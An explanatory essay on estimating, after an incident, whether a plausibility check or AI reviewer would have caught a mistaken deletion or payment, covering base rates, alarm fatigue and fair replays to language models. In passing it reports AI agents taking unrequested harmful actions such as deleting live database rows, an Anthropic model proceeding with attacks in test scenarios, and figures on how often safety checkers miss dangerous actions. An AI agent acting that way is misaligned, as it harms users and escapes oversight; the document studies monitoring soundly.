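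Harm and intention can be measured separately. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade, on separate scales, how harmful the actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. That percentage applies only to flagged sessions, not to everyday work, and the grades depend on the model's interpretation of what users wanted. But a review using the same scales could find approved instructions that nobody had really asked for.

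Anthropic has also published something close to this count. It ran its checker on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code had taken for the company's employees. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions. After a second stage reasoned about the flagged actions, 0.4% of the harmless ones were still flagged. Employees of an AI company may not be typical users, and an action can look dangerous without being rare. Still, a reviewer who thinks a command looked alarming should know how often harmless commands look alarming too.

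### Getting the count from an organisation's own logs

Published figures are rarely enough to establish whether one company's deletion or transfer was unusual. Even with a complete breakdown of a national system's payments by size, an investigator would be comparing a treasury team with every bank and business in the country. The most relevant evidence is in the organisation's own records, although it takes some work to extract.

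Reviewers need to count deletions carefully because software carries out so many of them. Systems that add cloud servers when demand rises remove them when it falls. Many programming teams delete a branch as soon as they have merged its changes, and retention rules erase expired records on a schedule. If reviewers include all these deletions, almost any deletion looks routine. They should separate scheduled deletions from those that a person ordered. They should also count the orders as well as the objects deleted, because a single order to delete 400 databases is a different kind of event from 400 separate orders that each delete one.

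The next task is to find out which of the earlier instructions were intended. Reversals are a good place to start. If somebody restored the databases the same day, recalled the payment, or cancelled the order within minutes, the instruction may well have been a mistake. But people also reverse correct instructions when plans change, and some mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone. Recalled payments may also include frauds and duplicates, so reviewers should record the reason for each reversal.

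For orders that nobody reversed, the best evidence of intent is a document written before the order. A payment that matches an invoice in amount and recipient was almost certainly intended. Reviewers can check a deletion against the list in the plan that authorised it, if somebody wrote the plan independently of the order. If no such document exists, reviewers can ask the order's author, who may remember a large deletion from last month but probably not one from three years ago. When there are thousands of orders, a random sample of about a hundred is enough for a rough answer.

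Suppose the hosting company finds 140 orders in five years that each deleted more than 300 databases. Scheduled software issued 80 of them and operators issued the other 60. One of the operators' orders contained the wrong list and led to a same-day restoration. Of the remaining 59, the reviewers match 57 to separate plans and can't explain two. They can now report that operators placed an order of this size about once a month, and that at least 57 of the 60 were intended. That would make it hard to call the order for 400 anomalous because of its size, though it might still have been anomalous in some other way.

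The reviewers should keep the unexplained orders in the result. The base rate is 3 in 60 (5%) if both were mistakes and 1 in 60 (1.7%) if neither was. The reviewers should not narrow that range by assuming an order was intended because no one said otherwise. How useful a check would be at these base rates is a separate calculation.

Banks and other organisations that already run plausibility checks can also count the instructions that a check held and somebody later released. Each release looks like an unusual instruction that turned out to be intended. The experience with permission requests suggests that a release by a single click is weak evidence that the instruction was intended. The evidence is much stronger if the customer stated the amount and the recipient unprompted in a phone call before the release.

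Changes to limits can be informative for the same reason. The PRA reports that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of automated price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, and that 31 of those changes raised the limit. A trader who raises a limit may intend a large trade. If traders have to record their reason in the system, a reviewer can later count those trades.

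Organisations can make the next count easier by recording, when an instruction arrives, what its author intended as well as what it contained. The hosting company could ask operators to type how many databases they expect to delete, and which service those databases belong to, before they paste in the list. Logs should also include the details that distinguish an instruction from similar ones. Anthropic found that the same upload of code could be routine or a leak depending on where it was going, so its checker now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A company that had logged only the size and time of each upload could not make that comparison later.

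A company also has to keep records of uneventful operations. If it stores incident files for years but deletes ordinary logs after a month, the record of the March deletion of 380 databases will be gone by the time anyone asks whether 400 was an unusual number.

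## Working out what a plausibility check could have achieved

Counting earlier instructions gives reviewers a base rate. To judge whether a check would have caught the mistake without raising too many false alarms, they also need to work out how many of the company's other instructions it would have flagged. Most of this is arithmetic, and the results are often surprising.

### How many alarms are real

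Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged instructions that are mistaken. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, that share is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The numerator is the share of all instructions that are both mistaken and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all instructions that are flagged.

Suppose a company handles a million instructions a year, of which 20 are mistaken. Its check has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported for its checker of AI agents' actions. The check flags 18 of the 20 mistakes. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,980 intended instructions, or about 4,000. Of the roughly 4,018 alarms, 18 are real, or about one in 223.

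This is a reasonable check. The chance that an instruction was mistaken is 1 in 50,000 before an alarm and more than 200 times as high after one. But mistakes are so rare that the chance is still low. For half the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag only 18 of the 999,980 intended instructions, a false-alarm rate of 0.0018%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about software that looks for computer break-ins, which are also rare. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software, and that a low enough rate may sometimes be unattainable. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging a plausibility check, because one that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99.998% of the company's instructions.

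The company could run the check only on riskier instructions, such as large deletions. In the invented count, between one and three of the operators' 60 orders for large deletions were mistaken. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, between 79% and 92% of alarms about those orders would be real. But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% across all kinds of instructions probably won't hold for large deletions, since most of them look a little alarming. If the check flagged 20% of the intended deletions, only 7% to 19% of its alarms would be real. Reviewers therefore need a false-alarm rate and a base rate for the same kind of instruction.

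### Why limits at absurd sizes work

Suppose the company instead sets a cap at a size that almost nobody should need. In a year, 6 of the 20 mistakes and one intended instruction exceed it, so six of the seven alarms are real.

The cap does so well because intended instructions become very rare at extreme sizes, while slips do not. A company has only so much money to send and so many databases to delete, but an extra zero multiplies an amount by ten however much money the company has. Citigroup's London trader multiplied the order by more than 7,600 by using the wrong field. The New York desk's cap of $4 billion was about 69 times the basket the trader meant to sell, so it left plenty of room for real business. The mistaken basket was still far above it.

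A cap can also be applied without guessing what the person giving the instruction intended, which is where general judgement is weak. Because it stops so few intended instructions, a company can make it a hard block and handle the rare exception by hand. The FCA adds that a hard block on the total value of a basket makes it harder to abuse the order system deliberately.

The cap still misses 14 of the 20 mistakes. They are probably the less harmful ones, but the order to delete 400 databases could easily be among them, because operators at that company give orders of that size about once a month.

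Fixed rules do worse still when the danger lies in an instruction's wording rather than its size. In *SAFECLAW-R*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a model-based checker for the AI assistant OpenClaw and tested it on 2,000 cases involving Google's office software. It classified 95.2% correctly, compared with 61.6% for rules that match patterns in the text. But its false-alarm rate was 3.4%, which would mean about 34,000 false alarms in a million instructions.

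### When a question is worth asking

If only one alarm in 223 is real, whether the check is useful depends on how much trouble it is to ask a question and how much harm asking can prevent.

Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is mistaken, *L* the loss that asking about it prevents if it is mistaken, and *c* the loss that asking causes, including any delay, if it is not. Asking is worthwhile on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

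Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure. The procedure then makes sense if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

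For payments and deletions, the avoidable loss may be thousands of times the cost of a question, so the threshold can be very low. Suppose a needless question costs $10 and a question about a mistaken instruction saves $10,000. The company should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above about 1 in 1,000. The table applies these figures to three policies, assuming that every question about a mistake prevents the loss.

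| Policy | Questions | Mistakes stopped | Losses avoided | Cost of needless questions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every instruction | 1,000,000 | 20 | $200,000 | about $10 million | −$9.8 million |
| Ask when the general check raises an alarm | about 4,018 | 18 | $180,000 | about $40,000 | +$140,000 |
| Ask only above the extreme cap | 7 | 6 | $60,000 | $10 | +$59,990 |

At these prices, the general check is the best of the three, although more than 99% of its alarms are false. It breaks even when a mistake costs about 222 times as much as a needless question, and beats the cap when a mistake costs more than about 333 times as much. If every mistake cost $48 million, as Citigroup's did, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 4.8 million, and asking about every instruction would be worth the cost. So a low base rate alone doesn't show that a check would have been pointless.

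The table treats all mistakes as equally expensive, which is unfair to the cap, since the mistakes it stops are the largest.

Reviewers can also use the formula to work out how a past decision weighed the two kinds of harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that decides not to follow up alarms of which one in 223 is real is acting as if missing a real one does less harm than asking 222 needless questions. If its managers would reject that ratio when they saw it written down, the decision was poor whether or not a disaster followed.

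The second stage of Anthropic's checker cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, Anthropic reports. In the example of a million instructions, it would miss about two more mistakes and avoid some 81,000 needless questions. At $10 a question, the second stage is worthwhile unless a missed mistake costs more than about $390,000. The figures for missed actions rest on only 52 cases, so the true trade-off could be quite different.

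Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms lead to a retry without needing anyone's attention.

### What happens when alarms are frequent

The weakest point in the case for asking often is the table's assumption that people read each question and answer it properly. If nearly every alarm is false, people may start to dismiss alarms without looking, or loosen the check so that it stops bothering them, and either would lower the hit rate.

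Researchers call the first response alarm fatigue or alert fatigue, and much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, reports that doctors override more than 90% of drug-allergy warnings in current systems. At two large hospitals, the share rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* says that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the warnings that matter.

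High override rates alone don't prove this, because someone who read every alarm from the general check with perfect attention would still dismiss 222 of every 223. A more informative test is whether people respond differently when they receive more alarms.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined this using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut the acceptance rate to about a third of what it was. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

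But two other predictions failed. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months. These results suggest that many uninformative alarms at once overload people, and give less support to the idea that any alarm loses its effect over time. The study is observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also mention an influential earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

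People who supervise AI agents show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of code written by agents approved more of it over time and left 28% fewer comments. The paper takes this as a sign of habit, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is not decisive, since someone who keeps finding nothing wrong has a good reason to look less hard, and the paper concedes that some of the reduced effort may have been rational.

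Growing trust is a poorer explanation for the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, since the testers had no good reason to approve those commands at any stage. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic reports that the checker's performance did not change with session length. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but software plausibly would not tire as people do.

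The result in the table would reverse if employees were as inattentive as the testers. If they acted on only 13.6% of the general check's 18 real alarms, the testers' overall refusal rate, they would stop between two and three mistakes a year, fewer than the six above the cap. The check would avoid about $24,500 in losses, while needless questions would cost $40,000. The true cost would be lower because employees spend less time on questions they don't read, but most of the benefit would still be lost.

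How bad the fatigue gets probably depends on both how many alarms each person receives and how many are false. The general check's 4,018 alarms a year come to about 16 per working day. One person would have to deal with all 16, but 40 people sharing them would each see about two a week and might well read them.

The second response, loosening the check, is easy to observe among programmers. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, as when a request names a script without showing what it would do. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because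 people don't usually report sessions that went well.

Citigroup loosened a check in a more orderly way in March 2020, when it raised the price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time, because many stocks move by 5% in a volatile market for reasons unrelated to a mistaken order, so the old limit would have produced a lot of false alarms.

Citigroup's failure was that it didn't review the new limit until after the mistaken share order of May 2022. The FCA concludes that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders than the looser limit, which caught eight that day, worth $2.4 billion. The 5% limit would also have reduced the amount sold, though the FCA doesn't estimate by how much. The effect may have been modest, since the index of European shares fell by only slightly more than 4%. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the incident.

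Companies can also lose one check while removing another that seems redundant. In January 2021 Citigroup's staff turned off some checks in one system because CitiSmart, the firm's trade execution system, already performed them. According to the PRA, a software bug also disabled a separate control on duplicate orders. In May that system began generating about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The monitoring teams received no alert because the disabled control should have sent it.

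A reviewer who proposes a check should picture it after two years of false alarms, with the limits and habits the staff would have settled into by then. A check designed the week after a disaster, with everyone's full attention, will look much better than that.

### Choosing the telling feature afterwards

The calculations so far assume a fixed check. A reviewer who already knows about the mistake can instead base the check on whichever feature makes the mistake stand out, such as the length of the list, the time of day, the wording of the ticket or the "px7" prefix.

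Suppose reviewers look at 20 independent features, each of which marks 1% of instructions as extreme. The chance that an instruction is extreme on none of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the other 18% are extreme on at least one. A reviewer could therefore find something rare about almost one in five ordinary instructions and truthfully report that only 1% of instructions share it.

If each of 20 features marks 1% of instructions as unusual, at most 20% of instructions will be marked on at least one feature. Real features overlap, which lowers that share, and it would be only 1% if all 20 marked the same instructions. But if the features are independent, the most extreme one has to be about a 1-in-2,000 rarity to be as surprising as a 1-in-100 rarity on a single feature chosen in advance. Reviewers should at least list the features they considered, including those on which the instruction looked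 normal.

The company can't solve this by turning every feature into a rule, because twenty such rules would flag about 180,000 of its million instructions. Requiring an instruction to be extreme on two features would bring that down to about 17,000, but would miss any mistake that was extreme on only one.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured how often checking many rules at once produces false alarms. Each decision model, a type of model that answers a set of questions with probabilities rather than text, assessed whether an action proposed by a coding agent broke any of 23 rules, such as bans on permanently deleting data or sending data to outside servers. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 had an average false-alarm rate of 2.49% per rule, but it flagged 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%) under at least one rule.

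If the rules' errors had been independent, a false-alarm rate of 2.49% per rule would have led to interruptions on about 44% of actions. The lower figure of 30.6% suggests that several rules often raised false alarms about the same action. The gap may also arise because the per-rule rate includes false alarms about actions that broke some other rule, and those actions may be easier to misjudge. Nobody could have worked out the 30.6% from the per-rule rate, which is why Beno advises builders to measure interruptions per action.

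Clearer rules made Jev 1.14 more accurate. When each rule came with examples and counterexamples, the model interrupted 12 of the 252 harmless actions, or 4.8%. Its average false-alarm rate per rule fell to 0.83%, while the share of rule violations it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. The company would not have had to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other, as it does when it moves a limit up or down. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also detected more violations with the examples, but the share of harmless actions it interrupted rose from 11.9% to 16.3%.

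One AI model wrote all the actions and another checked the labels, so the interruption rates are not estimates of what programmers would experience. Beno also works for a company that builds this kind of product. The fuller rules spelled out distinctions that the labellers had used, so some of the "errors" under the short rules may have been defensible readings of a vague sentence.

The AI models that wrote the examples and counterexamples in this design had not seen the test cases, which is a useful precedent for incident reviews. Someone who drafts a rule after the deletion of the 400 databases has seen the only case that matters, and will naturally include a line about identifiers that begin with "px7". A reviewer who claims that this rule would have caught the order needs some reason to think that somebody would have written that line beforehand.

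## Replaying the instruction to an AI without giving away the answer

The panel reviewing the order to delete 400 databases claims that a check would have caught it. As a quick test, someone pastes the order and the ticket into a current language model and asks, "Is anything wrong here?" The model replies that 400 databases is a lot to delete at once and that some may be live. The panel concludes that an AI would have noticed the problem.

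A replay tests whether a checker flags a past instruction when given only the information available at the time. The panel's version is a poor replay, even if the model's reply is right. A model that objects to every large deletion would have given the same reply, so a single flag doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms. The model may also have learned something from its training data, the case file or the question that a checker would not have known on the day.

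Some companies run more careful replays. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, rebuilt the code changes that contributed to past incidents and had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, review each one as if it were still awaiting approval. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the engineers responsible for those incidents said that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or about 22%. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so Codex probably caught some risks that people had missed. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they read the comments, and in hindsight even a vague comment can look like a warning. OpenAI, which sells Codex, also doesn't report how often Codex raised similar concerns about harmless changes.

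### What the model remembers

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. If an incident happened before the cutoff, the data may include reports of it and its explanation. If a reviewer pastes in the instruction behind Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders and the model flags it, the reviewer can't tell whether the model is responding to the instruction itself or drawing on coverage of the lawsuit.

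The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it learned later, but this only partly worked when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They used nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before every model's training cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. The models did better on the questions whose answers they could have read. When they were told to use only information from before 2023, 52% of that advantage remained.

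Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the older questions were not simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

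Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether it has ignored later events. The models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events when told not to, yet they kept a larger advantage from knowing about them than the other models did. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would work especially poorly for a notorious outage.

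The wording of the instruction makes some difference. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models leaked less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. But no wording made the models reliable, and more capable models still leaked later knowledge.

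A date can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't recall a particular event. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of US economic data, exactly as published at the time, and asked for trading ideas. Each snapshot came in four versions:

- the data with its date and other identifying context
- the data with the date alone
- the data with neither
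- the data with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then measured how much more often each model predicted falling prices in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than in three calm years. Adding only the date widened this difference significantly in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. In one version of Qwen3.6, the difference grew by 23.7 percentage points.

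With false dates, the models' pessimism tended to follow the date instead of the data. The effect was largest in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points greater when Jia sorted them by false date than by true date. Changing the date to disguise an old order is therefore risky, because the model may bring in whatever it associates with the new date. Deleting the date is safer, but Jia warns that this removes the trigger and leaves the knowledge in place. The date is also not always the main clue, since the identifying context had a larger effect than the date for GPT-5.4-mini.

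It is better to use a model whose cutoff precedes the event, though published cutoffs are only approximate. Jia estimated each model's effective cutoff from the last month whose market outcome it could still recall with some regularity. Twelve models gave usable results, with effective cutoffs ranging from December 2023 to October 2025. Among the seven that had an official cutoff, the effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier for five, the same for one, and a month later for one.

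For a replay, an effective cutoff earlier than the official one is mostly harmless, because the model's training data then covers less of the recent past than the official date suggests. But it would be a mistake to pick a model whose official cutoff falls after the incident because its effective cutoff falls before. Jia's measure tracks memory of market movements, and the last few months of training data might still include reports of one widely covered disaster. A sensible precaution is to use a model whose official cutoff is several months before the incident. The reviewer also has to turn off web search, which Jia notes is on by default in several recent services, or the model may find the published explanation.

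These conditions are easy to meet for the order to delete 400 databases. The review took place two weeks later, nobody had published an account of the incident, and any model then in use would have finished training before it happened. A company that expects to run replays should therefore run them soon after an incident and record which model it used.

Old and famous incidents are harder to replay because a model with an early enough cutoff may be too weak to stand in for any checker that a company would install now. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) describes two alternatives that finance researchers have tried. One is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, which is secure but takes a lot of computing power. The other is to hide the names, which worked for short news headlines, but there is evidence that models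 can work out the hidden names in long documents. A disguised case should therefore be as short as the original instruction allows.

### What the case file gives away

The file can give away the answer even to a model whose training data didn't include the incident, as happened with the hospital cases that Zhu and colleagues studied. Other tests in their audit are relevant to building a replay.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six AI agents that could order up to eight examinations and see the real results. Although the agents could have made up for a sparse starting file by ordering the right tests, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher on average when they started from a summary written with hindsight, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. Their ranking hardly changed. A replay based on a file that leaks the answer may therefore still show which of two checkers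 is better, but it will overstate how many mistakes either would catch.

Visible redactions can make the answer easier to guess. When the researchers replaced diagnostic terms with a placeholder, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the terms did not have this effect. A deletion order with "[removed]" in the middle similarly draws the model's attention to the gap, so an edited order should read as if nothing were missing.

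A checker may also ask for something that nobody looked up at the time, such as which service a database belonged to, and someone then has to supply an answer. Zhu and colleagues studied language models that invent the results of tests a patient never had. Telling these models the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing, so this was a minor source of hindsight. But the invented results were often too neat. When one model had the diagnosis and the full history, it replaced 61% of the results that were surprisingly normal for the disease with the typical abnormal value, compared with 39% when it knew only the patient's sex and main complaint. In a replay, answers should come only from records as they stood at the time. If no record exists, the checker should be told so, as it would have been on the day.

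The checker also has to choose its own questions. Ling found that models were far better at picking out the decisive facts from a complete case than at asking for them one by one. Allowing more requests narrowed the gap, but after twelve requests the diagnosis was still right in only 52.5% of cases, compared with 77.3% when the model picked the same number of facts in retrospect. Replacing open questions with a fixed menu of things to ask about did not help. The model was right in 31.7% of cases after three requests, compared with 75.0% in retrospect. A reviewer who includes the customer register's entry for "px7" because the checker "could have looked it up" therefore removes the hardest part of the task.

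Software development offers a good model for freezing a file, because programmers' tools store every past state of the code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) took 40 security flaws that Airbnb had found and fixed, and traced each to the code change that introduced it. In the replay, a reviewing agent saw each change and the rest of the code as it stood when the change went in. Only a second model saw the ticket describing the flaw, and it judged whether the agent's findings would have dealt with the flaw.

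GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% of the 40 flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The researchers had also improved the agent's instructions by studying its failures, and they acknowledge that such instructions may fit the test cases too closely. They excluded flaws that arose from several changes together, which makes scoring cleaner but leaves out a kind of mistake that may be especially hard to see.

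### What the question gives away

Asking a model "Is anything wrong here?" hints that something probably is. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured how much such a hint can help. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers, for example by changing a number in the introduction so that it contradicted the results. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and figures. Both were older open models, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current systems can find. But a reviewer who includes such a hint when replaying an instruction could roughly double the apparent hit rate, although nobody would have known to include it at the time.

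The hint may also raise the false-alarm rate. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, keeping the code the same while changing the text around it. In one comparison, they asked the models either to verify that the code met security standards or to identify security threats. Alarming wording made the models more likely to call code vulnerable, but raised hits and false alarms by nearly equal amounts. Models often switched their verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. Telling them the result of an earlier analysis also swayed them, which is a good reason to remove other reviewers' comments from the file unless the checker would have seen them.

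Asking for an explanation can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge whether code met its requirement, using one correct and one faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models rejected more of the correct solutions when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any problem. A reviewer who asks an AI what is wrong with an instruction and how to correct it is likely to get an answer even if nothing is wrong with it.

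A replay can still use a suspicious question if that question is part of the ordinary prompt. For example, a company might install a checker whose only job is to look for mistakes, and that checker would receive the same question about every order. The replay then has to ask it about harmless orders too, to measure how often the question causes false alarms.

The model can also suspect that the scenario is a test, and the effect is hard to predict. It may look harder for a trap, or it may take less care because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the Anthropic incidents described earlier, signs that the surroundings were real or fake changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote but not how often it went ahead, though it was carrying out attacks rather than checking instructions.

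An order sent in a chat window with only a tidy ticket doesn't look much like ordinary work. The reviewer should send it through the checker's usual interface, in its original format and among other orders. The reviewer can also count the replies that mention a test. If they are as common for harmless orders as for the fatal one, the comparison between the two is probably fair, although the results for both may differ from those in live use.

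### Running a fair replay

Most of these remedies cost little. A replay that includes them would go as follows:

1. Decide where in the process the checker would have sat, and freeze the records that would have reached it at that moment. Use the originals, not the incident report.
2. Choose a model whose official cutoff falls several months before the incident, and turn off web search. If no suitable model exists, disguise the case and say so in the review.
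3. Use the prompt that the checker would have had on an ordinary day.
4. Add look-alike controls, which are intended instructions that resemble the mistaken one, and a random sample of everyday instructions.
5. Write down what counts as a flag before running anything.
6. Run every instruction several times, each time in a fresh session, and have somebody score the replies without knowing which instruction was the fatal one.
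7. Report how often the checker flagged the fatal instruction and how often it flagged the controls, with the number of cases behind each figure.

The definition of a flag matters because models rarely answer with a plain yes or no. A model might delete the databases and add that deletions are permanent, or it might ask whether a backup exists before going ahead. One workable rule is to count a reply as a flag only if the checker holds the order. The same rule has to apply to the controls, or the reviewer will count a general remark about backups as a catch for the fatal order and as harmless politeness for the others. The reviewer can separately record whether a flag named the real problem. A checker that holds the order because of its size may prompt the operator to look at the list again, but the operator may just as easily confirm that 400 is the right number.

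Repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it flags the fatal order in all 20 runs, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it would flag that order at least 86% of the time. That figure applies only to the fatal order and can't serve as the hit rate for mistaken orders in general, since the others might look different. Similarly, running 10 controls 10 times each still gives only 10 control cases.

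The reviewer should also record the model's exact version and settings. Jia ran one version of Qwen3.6 at three levels of numerical precision, a setting that users seldom see. The effect of adding a date was 19.3 points at one level, 17.2 at another and 5.6 at the third.

A convincing replay needs many controls. As with the count of correct payments, finding no false alarms in *n* controls can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, so 100 controls without a false alarm still allow a rate of about 3%. The table applies this to the company that handles a million instructions a year, 20 of them mistaken.

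| Controls, none of them flagged | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible | False alarms a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 750 | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 166,000 | 0.0018% | 18 |

With 100 clean controls, the company could still face 30,000 false alarms a year and at most 20 real ones. It would need about 166,000 controls to show that roughly half of its alarms would be real. Software can run that many if the company has kept the records, but a person would also have to confirm that at least the instructions the checker flags were intended.

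These calculations require a random sample of the instructions that the checker would handle. Look-alike controls are harder than average, so they can't give the false-alarm rate for all instructions, but they test whether the checker can tell the fatal order from orders that resemble it. A thousand password resets would not test this, even though almost any checker would look precise on them.

A check that covers only one risky kind of instruction needs fewer controls. The hosting company found 57 large deletions that operators had certainly intended. If a checker flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate for such orders could still be about 5%. But between one and three of the operators' 60 large deletions were mistaken. If the checker caught 90% of mistaken deletions and wrongly flagged 5% of intended ones, between 23% and 49% of its alarms would be real, which many companies would find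 acceptable.

### Atlassian's deletion of customer sites

On 5 April 2022, Atlassian, which makes Jira and other software for teams, mistakenly deleted hundreds of its customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. Atlassian (2022) reports in a detailed review of the mistake that 775 customers lost access, some for up to 14 days. The review is a good basis for designing a replay, though what follows is only a design.

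Atlassian had built the functions of Insight, an older add-on app, into one of its main products and wanted to remove the old app from the sites that still had it. One team requested the deletion and another ran it, using an existing script. The script needed the apps' identifiers, but the requesting team supplied the identifiers of the sites where the apps were installed.

The script passed these identifiers to an interface that could delete either an app or a whole site, depending on the kind of identifier. The interface treated the input as correct and did not require the caller to confirm which kind of deletion was intended. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, it deleted 883 sites, one after another.

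Several earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Colleagues who reviewed the script concentrated on which interface it called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to. A trial in a test environment couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the identifiers did not exist there. The team then ran the script on 30 real sites, and it correctly removed only the app. Those 30 identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct, so the successful trial gave false reassurance about the next list.

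Atlassian's monitoring did not raise an alarm either, because a standard workflow deleted the sites. A customer opened the first support ticket at 07:46, eight minutes after the deletions began.

Anyone who asks whether an AI would have noticed has to say where the AI would have been.

| Position of the checker | What it would have seen | What it would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the script | The code, the interface it called and probably the purpose of the job | The list, and what each identifier referred to |
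| Watching the trial in the test environment | A script being tested with identifiers that did not exist there | The real sites and apps |
| Watching the run on 30 sites | The app disappearing as planned | The list for the next run |
| At the deletion interface | Each identifier and whether it belonged to a site or an app | The purpose of the job |
| Monitoring the live service | Sites disappearing through a standard workflow | The purpose of the job |

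The job was meant to remove an app, but the identifiers belonged to sites. A checker could recognise the mistake only if it knew both facts. At the interface, a request to delete one of these sites may have looked exactly like a request to delete a site whose owner had closed it. If the requests were identical, any checker that judged them one at a time, however capable, would have had to treat them alike, so its hit rate would equal its false-alarm rate. A reviewer can work this out without running a model.

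A checker that watched the whole series would have had another clue, since the interface was deleting a site about every 1.6 seconds. Atlassian would have to count how often it had deliberately deleted sites in bulk to find out how unusual that was.

If a checker reviewed the script together with the list, how obvious the anomaly was depends largely on details that only the original records can settle. Site and app identifiers may have looked different, or both may have been strings of random characters. The checker might have been able to look them up or compare them with the 30 from the earlier run. The frozen file should contain the list exactly as the second team received it. Introducing the list as "883 site IDs" would give the model the answer.

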